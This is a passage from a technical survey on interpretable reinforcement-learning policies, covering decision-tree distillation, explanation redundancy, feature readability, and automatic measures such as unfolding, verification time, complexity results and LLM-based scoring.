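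The same approach worked when Kohler and colleagues turned the classification of four data points into an MDP in which the next point is drawn at random, whatever the agent does. The policy then cannot influence which states lie behind the bounds, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Standard algorithms consistently found the best tree. Classification also removes the delay between an action and its reward, which could itself make learning easier. But the runs with the true position kept that delay and did far better than the runs without the position, so hidden features remain the most likely cause of the difficulty.

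### How far the negative result reaches

The grid experiment uses a slightly different objective from the original method. A positive ζ rewards each test, whereas Topin and colleagues penalize tests. Kohler and colleagues need this bonus because they apply one discount factor, 0.99, to both tests and real actions, so every test delays all later rewards by a step. In the goal cell, an agent that tests before each action collects its reward only every second step. At ζ = 0, their formulas give the one-test tree a value of about 48.8, which is lower than the 49.75 for the tree that always goes right, even though that tree never reaches the goal from half of the cells.

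If tests caused no discounting, as in most of the original experiments, the one-test tree would have a value of about 98 even after a penalty of 0.01 per test, while always going right would still have a value of 49.75. The correct tree would then be much easier to distinguish from the trivial one. The features would still be hidden, so the theoretical difficulty would remain, but the 3% success rate may not apply.

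In a supplement to the paper, which reviewers did not necessarily check, Kohler and colleagues repeated the cart-pole experiment under conditions closer to the original. They used trees of at most two tests per path, and the highest possible return was 200. Topin and colleagues had reported average returns of 198.72 with DQN and 199.32 with PPO, two widely used deep-learning algorithms. At the original penalty of 0.01, the best averages in the repetition were 24 and 119. Some trees reached returns of up to 175, but the most frequent ones repeated a single action or a single test forever. Trees distilled from a network typically reached 185 and at best 200.

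The PPO comparison is more informative than the DQN one because the training lengths were closer. Kohler and colleagues trained PPO for 4 million time steps, while Topin and colleagues report a maximum of 3.2 million. For DQN, Kohler and colleagues trained for 1 million time steps, but Topin and colleagues report 1 million episodes. A cart-pole episode can last 200 steps, so the original DQN may have had far more training. Kohler and colleagues also had to guess how the original method enforced its depth limit, and they did not repeat the third algorithm, which had reached a perfect score of 200.

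They recommend that researchers work on distillation or on trees whose structure is fixed in advance. They add that nobody has a good way to choose the candidate tests, or to choose ζ for a desired balance between path length and return. Their supplement also warns that distillation can fail because of how the teacher breaks ties. On the four-cell grid, several actions are equally good in the goal cell. If the teacher always takes the first of these in its list, it goes left there, and its policy uses three different actions, which no tree with one test can copy. When the teacher broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best one-test tree.

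### Tests that the decision does not need

Even the shortest path may contain more tests than a reader needs to justify the action. In the smaller braking tree, a fast cart on a wet track without an alarm reaches "brake" after three tests. The first test, for the alarm, doesn't matter here because the cart would also brake if the alarm were on, so "fast" and "wet" are enough to guarantee the action.

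Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path explanation-redundant. They look for a set of conditions that guarantees the output whatever the values of all other features, and from which no condition can be dropped. The check takes the conditions on the path one at a time, removes each and looks for a path to a different output that has become possible:

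- The smaller braking tree has two paths to "coast". One requires no alarm and a slow cart, and the other requires no alarm, a fast cart and a dry track.
- Without the alarm condition, "fast" still rules out the first path and "wet" still rules out the second, so the alarm condition can go.
- Without "fast", the first path becomes possible. Without "wet", the second does. Both conditions have to stay.

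This redundancy differs from the useless nodes in the previous section. The smaller braking tree has no useless nodes, since the action depends on all three features and any tree for it needs at least three tests. Every three-test tree for this behaviour also starts with the alarm, because if the root were "fast" or "wet", both branches would need their own alarm test. The redundancy comes from the tree format, which makes every path start at the same root.

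The number of tests a reader must follow for one decision can grow without limit. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* for a function that is true if any of m features is true. Suppose a robot must stop if any of m sensors fires. Whatever order the tree tests the sensors in, one path to "stop" has m − 1 silent sensors followed by one that fires. The reader of that path follows m tests, although the last sensor firing is enough to guarantee the action.

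Izza and colleagues also measured redundancy in trees a commercial tool had learned from public classification datasets, with a maximum depth of 6. Of the 30 datasets they list, 27 gave a tree with at least one redundant path. The median share of redundant paths was about 32%, and the highest was 86%. On the redundant paths, an average of 17% to 45% of the features were unnecessary, depending on the dataset. Even in published examples of trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree, 55% to 75% of the paths were redundant, and one path for judging tic-tac-toe positions tested five squares where two were enough.

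None of these trees was a policy. The share of paths that are redundant is also a poor guide to how often a reader would meet one. In the tree for the biodegradation dataset, 30% of the paths were redundant, but they covered only 1% of the possible cases. In the tree for the car dataset, 86% of the paths were redundant, and they covered 89% of the possible cases. The earlier paper reports trees in which redundant paths covered as much as 98% of the cases. For a controller, the relevant weight for each path would be the share of time steps that follow it, as for expected path length.

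The figures also leave out redundant tests of the same feature, which are common in control. Izza and colleagues count features, combining all tests of the same feature into one condition. In the eight-force rule list, seven comparisons fail on the path to force 8, from "x < 1" to "x < 7". The last failure implies the others, so "x is at least 7" would be enough. Since the path involves only one feature, their measure counts none of these comparisons as redundant.

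Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. They did not test whether people understand the shorter sets of tests better. The shorter sets also don't reduce the work of tracing a state by hand, because a reader who starts at the root still has to answer every test on the path and needs a separate calculation to learn which answers were unnecessary. That calculation took at most 0.4 seconds per tree in their experiments with the commercial tool, so a designer could print the shorter reason beside each leaf. The shorter rule "Fast and wet: brake" also applies to more states than the full path, because it holds whether or not the alarm is on.

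## Whether the features, tests and actions can be read

Counts of nodes, leaves and tests don't measure how easy each test is to read. A tree with three tests per path can be unreadable if nobody knows what its features mean. A short tree is also harder to follow when its tests combine several features or its leaves hold more than one action.

### Physical quantities, objects and network outputs

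Qian and colleagues applied the same distillation procedure, ReShap, to a task with physical features and to games that the agent sees as images, so their trees allow a direct comparison. On Lunar Lander, the state consists of the craft's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and two flags that show whether each leg touches the ground. One of their example states takes this path:

```
vertical velocity <= -0.05?   yes (-0.580)
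angular velocity  <=  0.02?   yes (-0.050)
vertical velocity <= -0.10?   yes (-0.580)
-> fire the main engine
```

When the craft is falling, the tree fires the main engine, which slows it down. A reader can judge whether this makes sense, and would notice a mistake if the tree fired the main engine while the craft was rising.

MsPacman is a maze game in which the player collects pellets and avoids ghosts. The agent receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A convolutional neural network, the usual type for images, compresses them into 16 numbers, and the tree tests only these:

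```
F13 <=  0.81?   no  (6.81)
F7  <=  1.97?   yes (0.00)
F11 <= 20.08?   yes (11.71)
-> action 7
```

The tree chooses an action from 16 numbers that a neural network computes. Anyone who has those numbers can find the action, but the first test shows only that the network's thirteenth output, F13, was above 0.81. Readers can't tell whether an approaching ghost raises or lowers F13, or whether 0.81 is a sensible threshold, and they can't work out F13 from the screen without running the network.

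Qian and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the path in words and give a reason specific to the game. The resulting explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs, with no mention of a ghost, a pellet or a wall. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning and hope that models trained on both images and text can supply better features.

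Feature numbers also mean nothing outside the tree in which they appear. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), a forerunner of ReShap, distilled an agent trained on the same game with the same algorithm. Its example path compares Feature 12 with 14,173.283, Feature 4 with 2,304.729 and Feature 2 with 6,694.608, and also ends at action 7. Nobody can tell from the two trees whether they describe similar behaviour. The questions in ReShap's user study list values that fit this older tree rather than the one printed in the ReShap paper. Feature names such as "pole angle" or "distance to ghost" would have made the mix-up obvious.

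The position of an object in a game is easier to read than a network output, but harder to read than a physical quantity. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distilled networks for Atari games into trees and printed them as short Python programs. The features in these programs have names like "Ball.y", because a separate tool reads each object's coordinates from the game's memory. But the coordinates are rescaled, so the reader has to convert a test such as "Ball.x <= −0.61" back to pixels to find the place on the screen. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reader also has to know which shark is "Shark_0". A list of objects may also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues note that an agent in Seaquest can't respond to its oxygen level if the list omits it, and that object detectors may treat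 the walls in MsPacman as background.

### What makes a feature readable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, split "interpretable feature" into several properties, based on their work with social workers, doctors and other professionals who used machine-learning models. Among them are:

- **Readable:** the name uses words or codes that the user knows. Their example of an unreadable name is "x12".
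- **Human-worded:** the name is phrased as the user would phrase it. "Gender is male: TRUE" is readable but not human-worded.
- **Understandable:** the feature is a real-world quantity that the user can reason about. Horsepower qualifies, but normalised horsepower does not.
- **Meaningful:** the user has reason to believe that the feature is related to the output.
- **Simulatable:** the user could recompute the feature from the raw data. (Lipton used the word for whole models.)

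Applied to the features above, these definitions give the following ratings:

| | Pole angle | Ball.y, rescaled | F13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Understandable | Yes | After conversion to pixels | No |
| Meaningful | Yes | Yes | No way to judge |
| Simulatable | Yes | Yes, with the scaling formula | Only by running the network |

A feature needs a plain name to be readable, but the name alone is not enough. Zytek and colleagues worked with child-welfare screeners whose model used over 400 features, all chosen by people and written in natural language. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust still came from the features. One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the predicted risk, and could not imagine why that would protect a child.

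The Pong program of Kohler and colleagues contains a similar case. One of its six conditions tests the height of the opponent's paddle, which is easy to understand but a poor guide for moving one's own. The network had learned to rely on it because the heights of the opponent and the ball are 99.9% correlated. Policies that rely on it fail in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Because the feature had a descriptive name, unlike F13, the researchers could find the faulty condition and replace "Enemy.y" with "Ball.y". The edited program did as well as before in the normal game and avoided the drop in the modified one. Named features also let them add a rule in Seaquest that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, which raised the share of games in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

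Researchers rarely measure whether people can read the features, tests and actions. Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Of these, 49 claimed to produce such features, but only 30 of the 106 gave even a brief definition or a way to quantify them. Only one measured interpretability directly with users, by giving 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and asking them to calculate its value.

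Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, tried to score features automatically. They treat a feature as a group of pixels, words or time points and compare it with the groups that experts use, such as the organs in a surgical image. If experts have outlined these groups, the score works like this:

1. For each group that a method extracts, divide its overlap with the best-matching expert group by the combined area of the two.
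2. Give each pixel the average of these values over all extracted groups that contain it, or 0 if none does.
3. Average over all pixels.

Suppose an image has ten pixels and an expert divides it into two organs of five pixels each. A method extracts one group of five pixels, four from the first organ and one from the second. The group and the first organ share 4 pixels and together cover 6, so each pixel in the group scores 4/6, or 0.67. The other five pixels score 0, and the average over all ten gives a total score of 0.33.

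Popular methods scored poorly on the benchmark's six datasets, which come from cosmology, psychology and medicine and don't involve control. The outlines of ghosts and pellets could serve as expert groups for MsPacman, but someone would first have to find out which pixels influence F13. Even a perfect score would show only which part of the screen F13 depends on, not what a value of 6.81 means.

### Fewer tests or easier tests

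An ordinary test can't compare two features with each other, which is a serious handicap in games. Suppose a paddle and a ball can each be at heights 1 to 8, and the paddle should move up whenever it is below the ball. One test on the difference is enough: "paddle − ball < 0". With one-feature tests, the smallest tree is a kind of staircase:

```
if ball < 2:         stay
else if paddle < 2:  up
else if ball < 3:    stay
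else if paddle < 3:  up
...
else if ball < 8:    stay
else if paddle < 8:  up
else:                stay
```

This takes 14 tests and 15 leaves, the fewest possible for a tree whose tests each use one feature. Each leaf of such a tree covers a rectangle of paddle and ball heights. A rectangle that contains both (2, 2) and (5, 5) also contains (2, 5), where the paddle must move up, so the eight pairs with equal heights need eight separate leaves. For the same reason, the seven pairs in which the ball is exactly one step higher need seven more. With n heights, the staircase has 2n − 2 tests, or 198 for 100 heights.

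Kohler and colleagues let their trees test single features and also the difference between any two features, which is a restricted oblique test with weights of 1 and −1. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. Trees that tested only single features did not come close on these games, even with many nodes.

Restricting a test to the difference between two features keeps the arithmetic easy, since it takes one subtraction. A general oblique test can require much more. Silva and colleagues trained soft trees on a StarCraft II task with 37 features, so a single test could require 37 multiplications before the trees were converted.

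Kohler and colleagues argue that using differences between features doesn't make their programs harder to interpret, because a difference represents something like the distance along one axis. That is true of "Player.y − Ball.y", but the algorithm may subtract any feature from any other, whatever they measure. The Seaquest program in the paper makes 14 comparisons, not counting the rule the researchers added by hand. Two test a single feature, nine subtract positions along the same axis, and three mix the axes. One of these three, "Shark_0.y − Submarine_1.prev_x > 1.24", subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which has no obvious meaning.

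Their program for fertilising maize imitates a human expert's rule, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program chooses the same amount as the expert in every state, but all five of its tests subtract one kind of quantity from another, for example the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. A reader would struggle to recover the expert's three dates and amounts from these tests.

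These odd tests arise partly because there are so many pairs of features to choose from. Seaquest has 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. After Kohler and colleagues removed the features that never change, 54 features and 1,431 pairs remained. Among that many pairs, a meaningless difference can easily fit the data slightly better than a meaningful one.

One remedy is to let people decide which tests are allowed. dtControl, a tool that writes verified controllers as decision trees, lets users supply tests they find meaningful. SCoBots, a rule-based method that Kohler and colleagues compare with their own, uses named relations such as the distance between two objects, but it needs experts to narrow down the search. For game objects, a simple ban on tests that mix axes would have excluded the three strange tests in Seaquest, though it might have lowered the policy's return.

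### Measures that weigh the content of a node

Counting a decision tree's nodes gives the test "ball < 2" the same value as a test on a weighted sum of 37 features. The simplest correction is to give each part of a test a weight. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) evolves policies as equations and adds up the nodes of each equation, with different weights for different functions and variables. It takes the weights from Eureqa, a commercial program that searches for formulas. Experts can change the weights in advance to favour the elements they find acceptable, so the total reflects their preferences rather than a measurement of how hard the equation is to read.

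*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* instead derives the weights in its interpretability formula from people's answers. The researchers generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables and asked about them in an online survey. Each respondent answered four questions about a formula's output and four about its behaviour, such as whether it stays bounded as one variable changes. Every question had four options, and respondents also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The survey received 334 responses, for a total of 2,672 answers.

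The researchers then grouped the answers by four properties of the formula and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. For each one they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A linear model fitted to these products gave

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × consecutive non-arithmetic operations

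where size counts all variables, constants and operations, and the last term counts cases such as a sine inside a square root. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9, while wrapping an expression in a sine lowers it by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the sine is directly inside another non-arithmetic operation. The kind of operation therefore matters much more than the size. For the cart-pole tests, the angle alone scores 78.9 and "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity" scores 77.1. This gap is too small to mean much, because the model's average error on the survey data was 26% and it explained only about half of the variation.

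Custode and Iacca applied the formula to evolved tree policies. Shahnazari and colleagues describe Custode and Iacca's method as combining evolution with Q-learning. Genetti (2025) explains how a two-level method of this kind works in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management*. An outer loop evolves the tests by grammatical evolution, which builds expressions according to rules the designer writes in advance. An inner loop runs each tree and learns the best action for every leaf from the rewards. Because the designer's rules determine which tests can occur, they can exclude unreadable ones before the search starts.

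Applying the survey's formula to trees is risky because the survey questions contained no comparisons or if-then choices, so anyone who scores a tree has to decide how to count them. The eight-force rule list from the earlier sections has seven tests, each made up of an "if", a "<", the feature x and a constant. With the eight actions, this gives a size of 36, including 14 operations. If these operations count as arithmetic, the score is 64.9. If they count as non-arithmetic, it falls to 17.3 before any deduction for nesting. Nothing in the survey supports one figure over the other, although most people would find this rule list very easy.

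The formula also has no term for the meaning of a variable. "F13 < 0.81" and "pole angle < 0.81" get the same score.

### One action, a probability or an equation

A leaf is easiest to read when it holds one action with a clear name, but some policies use unclear names or none. In Pong, the paddle moves only up and down, but Kohler and colleagues' program returns LEFT and RIGHT. A questionnaire about a rival policy in their paper explains that LEFT means down and RIGHT means up. The MsPacman leaves in ReShap contain only numbers.

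If a leaf holds a probability for each action and the controller draws its action at random from them, a reader can understand the leaf perfectly and still predict the wrong action. One of ReShap's other models, a logistic regression for Lunar Lander, assigns probabilities of 0.03 to no engine, 0.38 to the left engine, 0.28 to the main engine and 0.31 to the right engine in one example state. ReShap always takes the most likely action. If it drew at random instead, a reader who predicted the left engine would be wrong 62% of the time.

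A percentage at a leaf can also show how closely the leaf matches the network, rather than how likely the tree is to choose an action. The MsPacman leaf above covers 76,141 recorded states. The network chose action 7 in 99.7% of them, while the tree chooses it in all of them.

An equation at a leaf is useful when the action is a quantity, such as the force of a motor. With a single number per leaf, the force jumps whenever the state crosses a threshold, while an equation lets it change smoothly. But the reader then has to calculate the action after following the path, which can be a lot of work. ReShap's linear regression for Lunar Lander, a single equation without a tree, requires adding eight products to a constant. For one example state, the result is about 2.02, which rounds to action 2, the main engine.

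The calculation is easy to check, but the equation makes little sense as an explanation. The left engine is action 1 and the right engine is action 3, so the value halfway between them, 2, means the main engine. Qian and colleagues themselves call this use of action numbers ill-posed. The lander crashed when it followed the equation.

### What it costs to make a soft tree readable

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree into one with yes-or-no tests. They keep only the feature with the largest weight at each test and the most probable action at each leaf. They also divide each test's threshold by the kept feature's weight, so that a reader can compare the threshold with the feature's raw value.

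Dropping the other features can discard important information. Suppose a soft test for cart-pole is "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity > 0". The angle has the larger weight, so the converted test is "angle > 0". If the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and swings left at 1 radian per second, the soft sum is −0.45, so the soft test is false but the converted test is true. The angular velocity affects the sum more despite its smaller weight, because its values are larger. In the paper's rule as written, "largest" also means most positive, so the conversion would keep a feature with a weight of 1 over one with a weight of −5.

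Rounding a test's answer to yes or no can change the action even if the test uses a single feature. Suppose a test gives its "true" branch a weight of 0.6. That branch's leaf chooses left with probability 0.6, and the other leaf does so with probability 0.1. The soft tree chooses left with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, so it favours right. The converted tree follows the "true" branch and always chooses left.

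Silva and colleagues report the mean return before and after conversion on four tasks. In the wildfire task, two drones track spreading fires. In the StarCraft II task, three units search for enemies.

| Policy | Cart-pole | Lunar Lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Same tree, converted | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Soft rule list | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
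| Same rule list, converted | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary tree fitted to the best model's actions | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

The performance lost in conversion varies greatly between tasks. Both converted policies still did much better than the neural network on the wildfire task, but neither was still useful on Lunar Lander. Both beat the ordinary fitted tree on all four tasks, but that tree is a weak comparison because Silva and colleagues fitted it once to recorded actions, without the repeated data collection that VIPER uses.

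The return before conversion is a poor predictor of the return afterwards. On the StarCraft II task, the soft rule list had the highest return of any policy, 11.3, but its return fell to 0.7 after conversion, well below the converted tree's. A designer who wants people to read the converted policy should therefore convert every candidate before choosing one.

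## Automatic measures for comparing trees with other kinds of policy

To tell whether a tree with 64 leaves is easier to understand than a neural network with 36 numbers, a designer needs a measure that applies to both. Leaf count and tree depth can be used to compare trees with each other, but they aren't defined for neural networks or linear policies. Counting parameters doesn't help much either, because understanding a threshold in a tree takes different work from understanding a weight in a network.

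### Running every policy as a plain program

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, translate all policies into the same kind of simple program and measure what it costs to run and store. They proceed as follows:

1. They take trained neural networks from a public collection as experts.
2. They distill each expert into 15 kinds of simpler policy: a linear one, ordinary trees in five sizes, oblique trees in five sizes, and small networks in four sizes. In the most successful variants, the simpler policy's own behaviour determines which states to collect after the first round, and the expert supplies the right action for each.
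3. They rewrite each distilled policy as Python code that performs one elementary operation after another. They call this unfolding.
4. They run the programs on the same processors for 100 episodes, and record the time per action and the size in bytes.

Time per action is a proxy for the effort of calculating one action by hand, which is Lipton's practical sense of simulatability. Policy size is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy, which is his stricter sense.

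One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar. Before unfolding, the program loads a saved model and calls its "predict" function, so a reader sees no calculation at all. The unfolded program computes a score for each action and picks the highest:

```
push left:    0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
don't push:  -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
push right:  -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
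```

At position −0.5 and velocity −0.01, the scores are 0.399, −0.753 and 0.353, so the car pushes left. At velocity 0.01 they are −0.218, −0.302 and 0.518, so it pushes right. In both cases it pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up momentum.

Measurements without unfolding are misleading. Kohler and colleagues found that folded policies of the same class almost always got similar values, however many parameters they had. This is probably because every call to a software library adds a fixed delay, which can be longer than the calculation when the policy is small. Libraries also process whole arrays of numbers at once, which speeds up networks but not a chain of if-then rules. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of networks with logic rules for timing the two without first putting them in a common language.

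### What the measurements showed

The study produced roughly 40,000 policies: 35,000 for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. Ordinary trees took less time per action than networks, but small networks sometimes took up fewer bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. For example, a Lunar Lander network with two hidden layers of two units each has 28 weights and 8 constants. It can be written as eight equations, while a tree with 64 leaves needs 63 tests, but few people would say that reading the equations helped them understand the lander better.

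No class of policy offered the best combination of return and measured simplicity in every environment. A network did best on Lunar Lander, and a tree did best on Pong. None of the distilled policies reached the target return on Seaquest, which has 180 state features in this version. Using total time per episode instead of average time per action didn't change these comparisons.

Kohler and colleagues also trained a model to predict the two measures from seven attributes of the environment. The number of state features was the strongest predictor of both, with an importance of 80.87 out of 100 for time and 35.52 for size. For size, the next most important attribute was the gap between the expert's return and the target, at 17.37.

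Part of this result follows from arithmetic. An unfolded linear policy needs one multiplication for each pair of a feature and an action, so it needs 6 on MountainCar and 3,240 on Seaquest, which has 18 actions. Adding features that an ordinary tree never tests doesn't lengthen the path through it. The importances are also based on only 16 environments and don't show how the effect differs between trees and networks.

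### A validation without participants

Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against published conclusions rather than recruiting participants. Trees scored as more interpretable than networks when measured by time, which agrees with earlier user studies that favoured trees over equations. When measured by size, networks could score better, which agrees with Lipton's remark that a compact network may be more transparent than a deep tree, though that remark was an argument and not an experimental finding. Either ranking of trees and networks would therefore have agreed with something already published. The comparison covers only the classic control tasks.

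The check supports unfolding, because larger trees should get worse values than smaller ones and did so only after unfolding. But a plain leaf count would pass the same test, so the check doesn't show that seconds or bytes are the right common scale for comparing trees with networks.

### Processor time and human effort

A processor and a person tracing a policy by hand both work step by step, so both take longer over ten tests than over two. Processor time is a less reliable guide to human effort when the steps are of different kinds. Python takes about as long to multiply two numbers as to compare them, because it spends most of the time interpreting the instruction. A person can see at a glance that −0.5 is below 0 but has to stop and calculate 30.830 × 0.01. Processor time therefore probably understates how much harder it is for people to trace networks and linear policies than trees.

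People can also simplify what they read. In the MountainCar policy, the choice between pushing left and right depends only on whether the velocity is below 0.044 × position + 0.013. A reader who has worked this out can use the short rule from then on, but the unfolded program still evaluates all three equations at every step.

Size in bytes depends on details that have nothing to do with the policy. The earlier section on counting compared a balanced tree and a rule list that choose among eight forces. Suppose the program text uses one-letter names and four spaces per level of indentation:

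| Way of writing the eight-force policy | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Balanced tree, nested "if" and "else" | 336 |
| Rule list, nested "if" and "else" | 468 |
| Same rule list, with "elif" (Python's "else if") | 168 |

The second and third versions contain the same tests in the same order, but one is almost three times as long because of its indentation. The unfolding therefore also has to fix choices such as indentation if trees and rule lists are to be compared in bytes. Replacing "s[0]" with "position" makes the program easier to read but adds four bytes each time, which counts against the policy. Neither measure reflects whether a feature is a pole angle or an unexplained network output.

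Kohler and colleagues acknowledge another limit of unfolding. If a policy contains a loop whose length depends on the state, its unfolded program changes from step to step and so has no single size.

### Verification time

Trees and networks can also be compared by the time a computer needs to prove something about the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER to obtain trees that a computer can check quickly. One property they checked is robustness, which is how far every feature can change before the policy's action could change.

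For a tree, the program calculates the distance from the given state to the nearest state in each leaf with a different action, and returns the smallest of these distances. The example state from the first section has a pole angle of −0.056, and the collapsed cart-pole tree pushes left whenever the angle is below 0. The action can change only once the angle has risen by 0.056, so the policy is robust up to that distance.

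Bastani and colleagues made this calculation for a Pong tree with 769 nodes at five random states, and each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. For a network on the same states, they used Reluplex, a tool that proves properties of neural networks. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Networks are harder to check because each unit of the usual type is either active or switched off, so every added unit doubles the number of combinations. A network with 32 units has over 4 billion, though a good tool can rule out most of them without checking them individually.

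Kohler and colleagues object that such times are hard to compare because trees and networks require different software. The objection is sound, and the Pong tests of the tree and the network differed in other ways too. Reluplex needed four rounds and located the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree calculation was accurate to 0.00001. VIPER had also distilled the tree from a different network than the one tested. A faster tool would shorten the network's verification time without making the network easier to read.

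Comparing policies within a single class avoids the software problem, but verification time then adds little to a count of nodes. A Pong tree from DAGGER, the method on which VIPER builds, had 7,967 nodes and took 36 to 40 seconds to verify. That is about 10 times as many nodes as the VIPER tree and 12 to 14 times the verification time.

Kohler and colleagues used verification time as a second check on their measures. For each environment, they generated 500 random questions asking whether any state in a certain region leads to an action in a certain range, and analysed the cases where the answer was no. Verification took longer for networks that were slower or larger in bytes. This agreement was to be expected, because larger networks need more operations, more text and more checking. It also doesn't show how trees compare with networks, because the check included only networks, to avoid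 mixing software.

They also credit Bastani and colleagues with the claim that trees are more interpretable because they are faster to verify. The VIPER paper doesn't make that claim; it presents verification as its aim and contrasts that aim with earlier work on interpretability.

How easily a computer can verify a tree differs from how easily a person can understand it. Nobody is likely to read a 769-node tree in full, but a computer can check its robustness at a state in three seconds. In a simplified Pong game, a 31-node tree from Bastani and colleagues played perfectly in 50 test runs. Using a verification tool, the researchers then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. They traced the failure to a poor action in one region, added a test at the root to correct it, and proved in under five seconds that the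 repaired tree never loses. Someone who traced single states through the original tree could have worked out every action correctly without noticing the flaw.

### The complexity of explanation queries

Verification times depend on the tool, but computational complexity theory can compare the difficulty of problems independently of any particular program. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if answering that question has lower computational complexity for models in the first class.

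Their models have yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The braking tree from the section on path length fits this description: the cart brakes if the alarm is on, or if it is fast on a wet track. Take a fast cart on a wet track with the alarm off. The four questions they study are then:

- **Minimum change:** how many features must change to get a different action? One is enough, since the cart coasts on a dry track.
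- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of features that guarantees the action? Here it is "fast" and "wet", as the earlier section found.
- **Checking a sufficient reason:** does a given set, such as "fast" alone, guarantee the action? It doesn't.
- **Counting completions:** if the alarm is off and nothing else is known, how many of the possible states lead to braking? One of four does.

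The results cover trees, linear models with a single threshold, and neural networks. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Theorists believe no efficient method exists for any of the other entries.

| Question | Trees | Linear models | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
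| Checking a sufficient reason | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Trees are in a lower complexity class than networks on all four questions, but neither trees nor linear models are better overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is computationally hard even for a tree. The procedure of Izza and colleagues avoids this difficulty by finding a sufficient reason that can't be shortened, although a different one may be smaller.

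Barceló and colleagues also show that finding the minimum change is harder for deeper networks, under standard assumptions and with a limit on the precision of the weights. For example, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36.

All of these results concern the hardest cases in a class. They don't score individual policies, and a particular large tree may well be harder to analyse than a particular small network. They also don't measure human effort. Barceló and colleagues write that they don't regard their notion of interpretability as definitive, because most definitions depend on people.

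Later papers differ in how accurately they report this work. Kohler and colleagues credit it with showing that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters, and with proposing to measure a policy's interpretability by that amount of computation. The theorems establish neither, because NP-completeness doesn't determine a rate of growth and the definition compares classes of models, not individual policies. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) repeats the definition accurately and extends the analysis to models that add up separate functions of each feature. For those models, the difficulty of a question can depend on whether features are continuous or discrete. For trees and networks, the paper found no such dependence when the question was finding a minimum change, checking a reason or counting. The distinction matters for control, where features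 such as angles are usually continuous.

### Scoring by language models

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, test whether a program survives translation into everyday language and back. Their score, LINT, uses GPT-4 in three roles:

1. An explainer receives the program and a description of its programming language, and describes in plain words what the program does. It may mention numbers but must not go through the code line by line or use programming jargon. Otherwise it could simply dictate the weights of a network.
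2. A verifier looks for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new explanation.
3. A reconstructor, which sees the explanation but not the program, writes five new programs from it.

The score is the similarity in behaviour between the original and the best of the five. One version measures this as the share of states in which both choose the same action, the same calculation as fidelity. Kohler and colleagues describe the method as measuring perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model), but LINT compares behaviour.

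Bashir and colleagues had no human participants either. They made programs harder to read on purpose and checked whether the score fell. Ten clearly written C programs all scored 1. Programs for the same tasks from a contest for unreadable code all scored 0. For policies that play MicroRTS, a strategy game, they inserted lines that have no effect. These are the average shares of matching actions:

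| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 policies found by a search algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 policies written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The baseline for these shares is 73.3%, the share of states in which a randomly chosen other policy from the first group matches the original. It is this high because much of the game consists of workers collecting resources. A score of 0.732 therefore means the explanation conveyed almost nothing specific about the policy.

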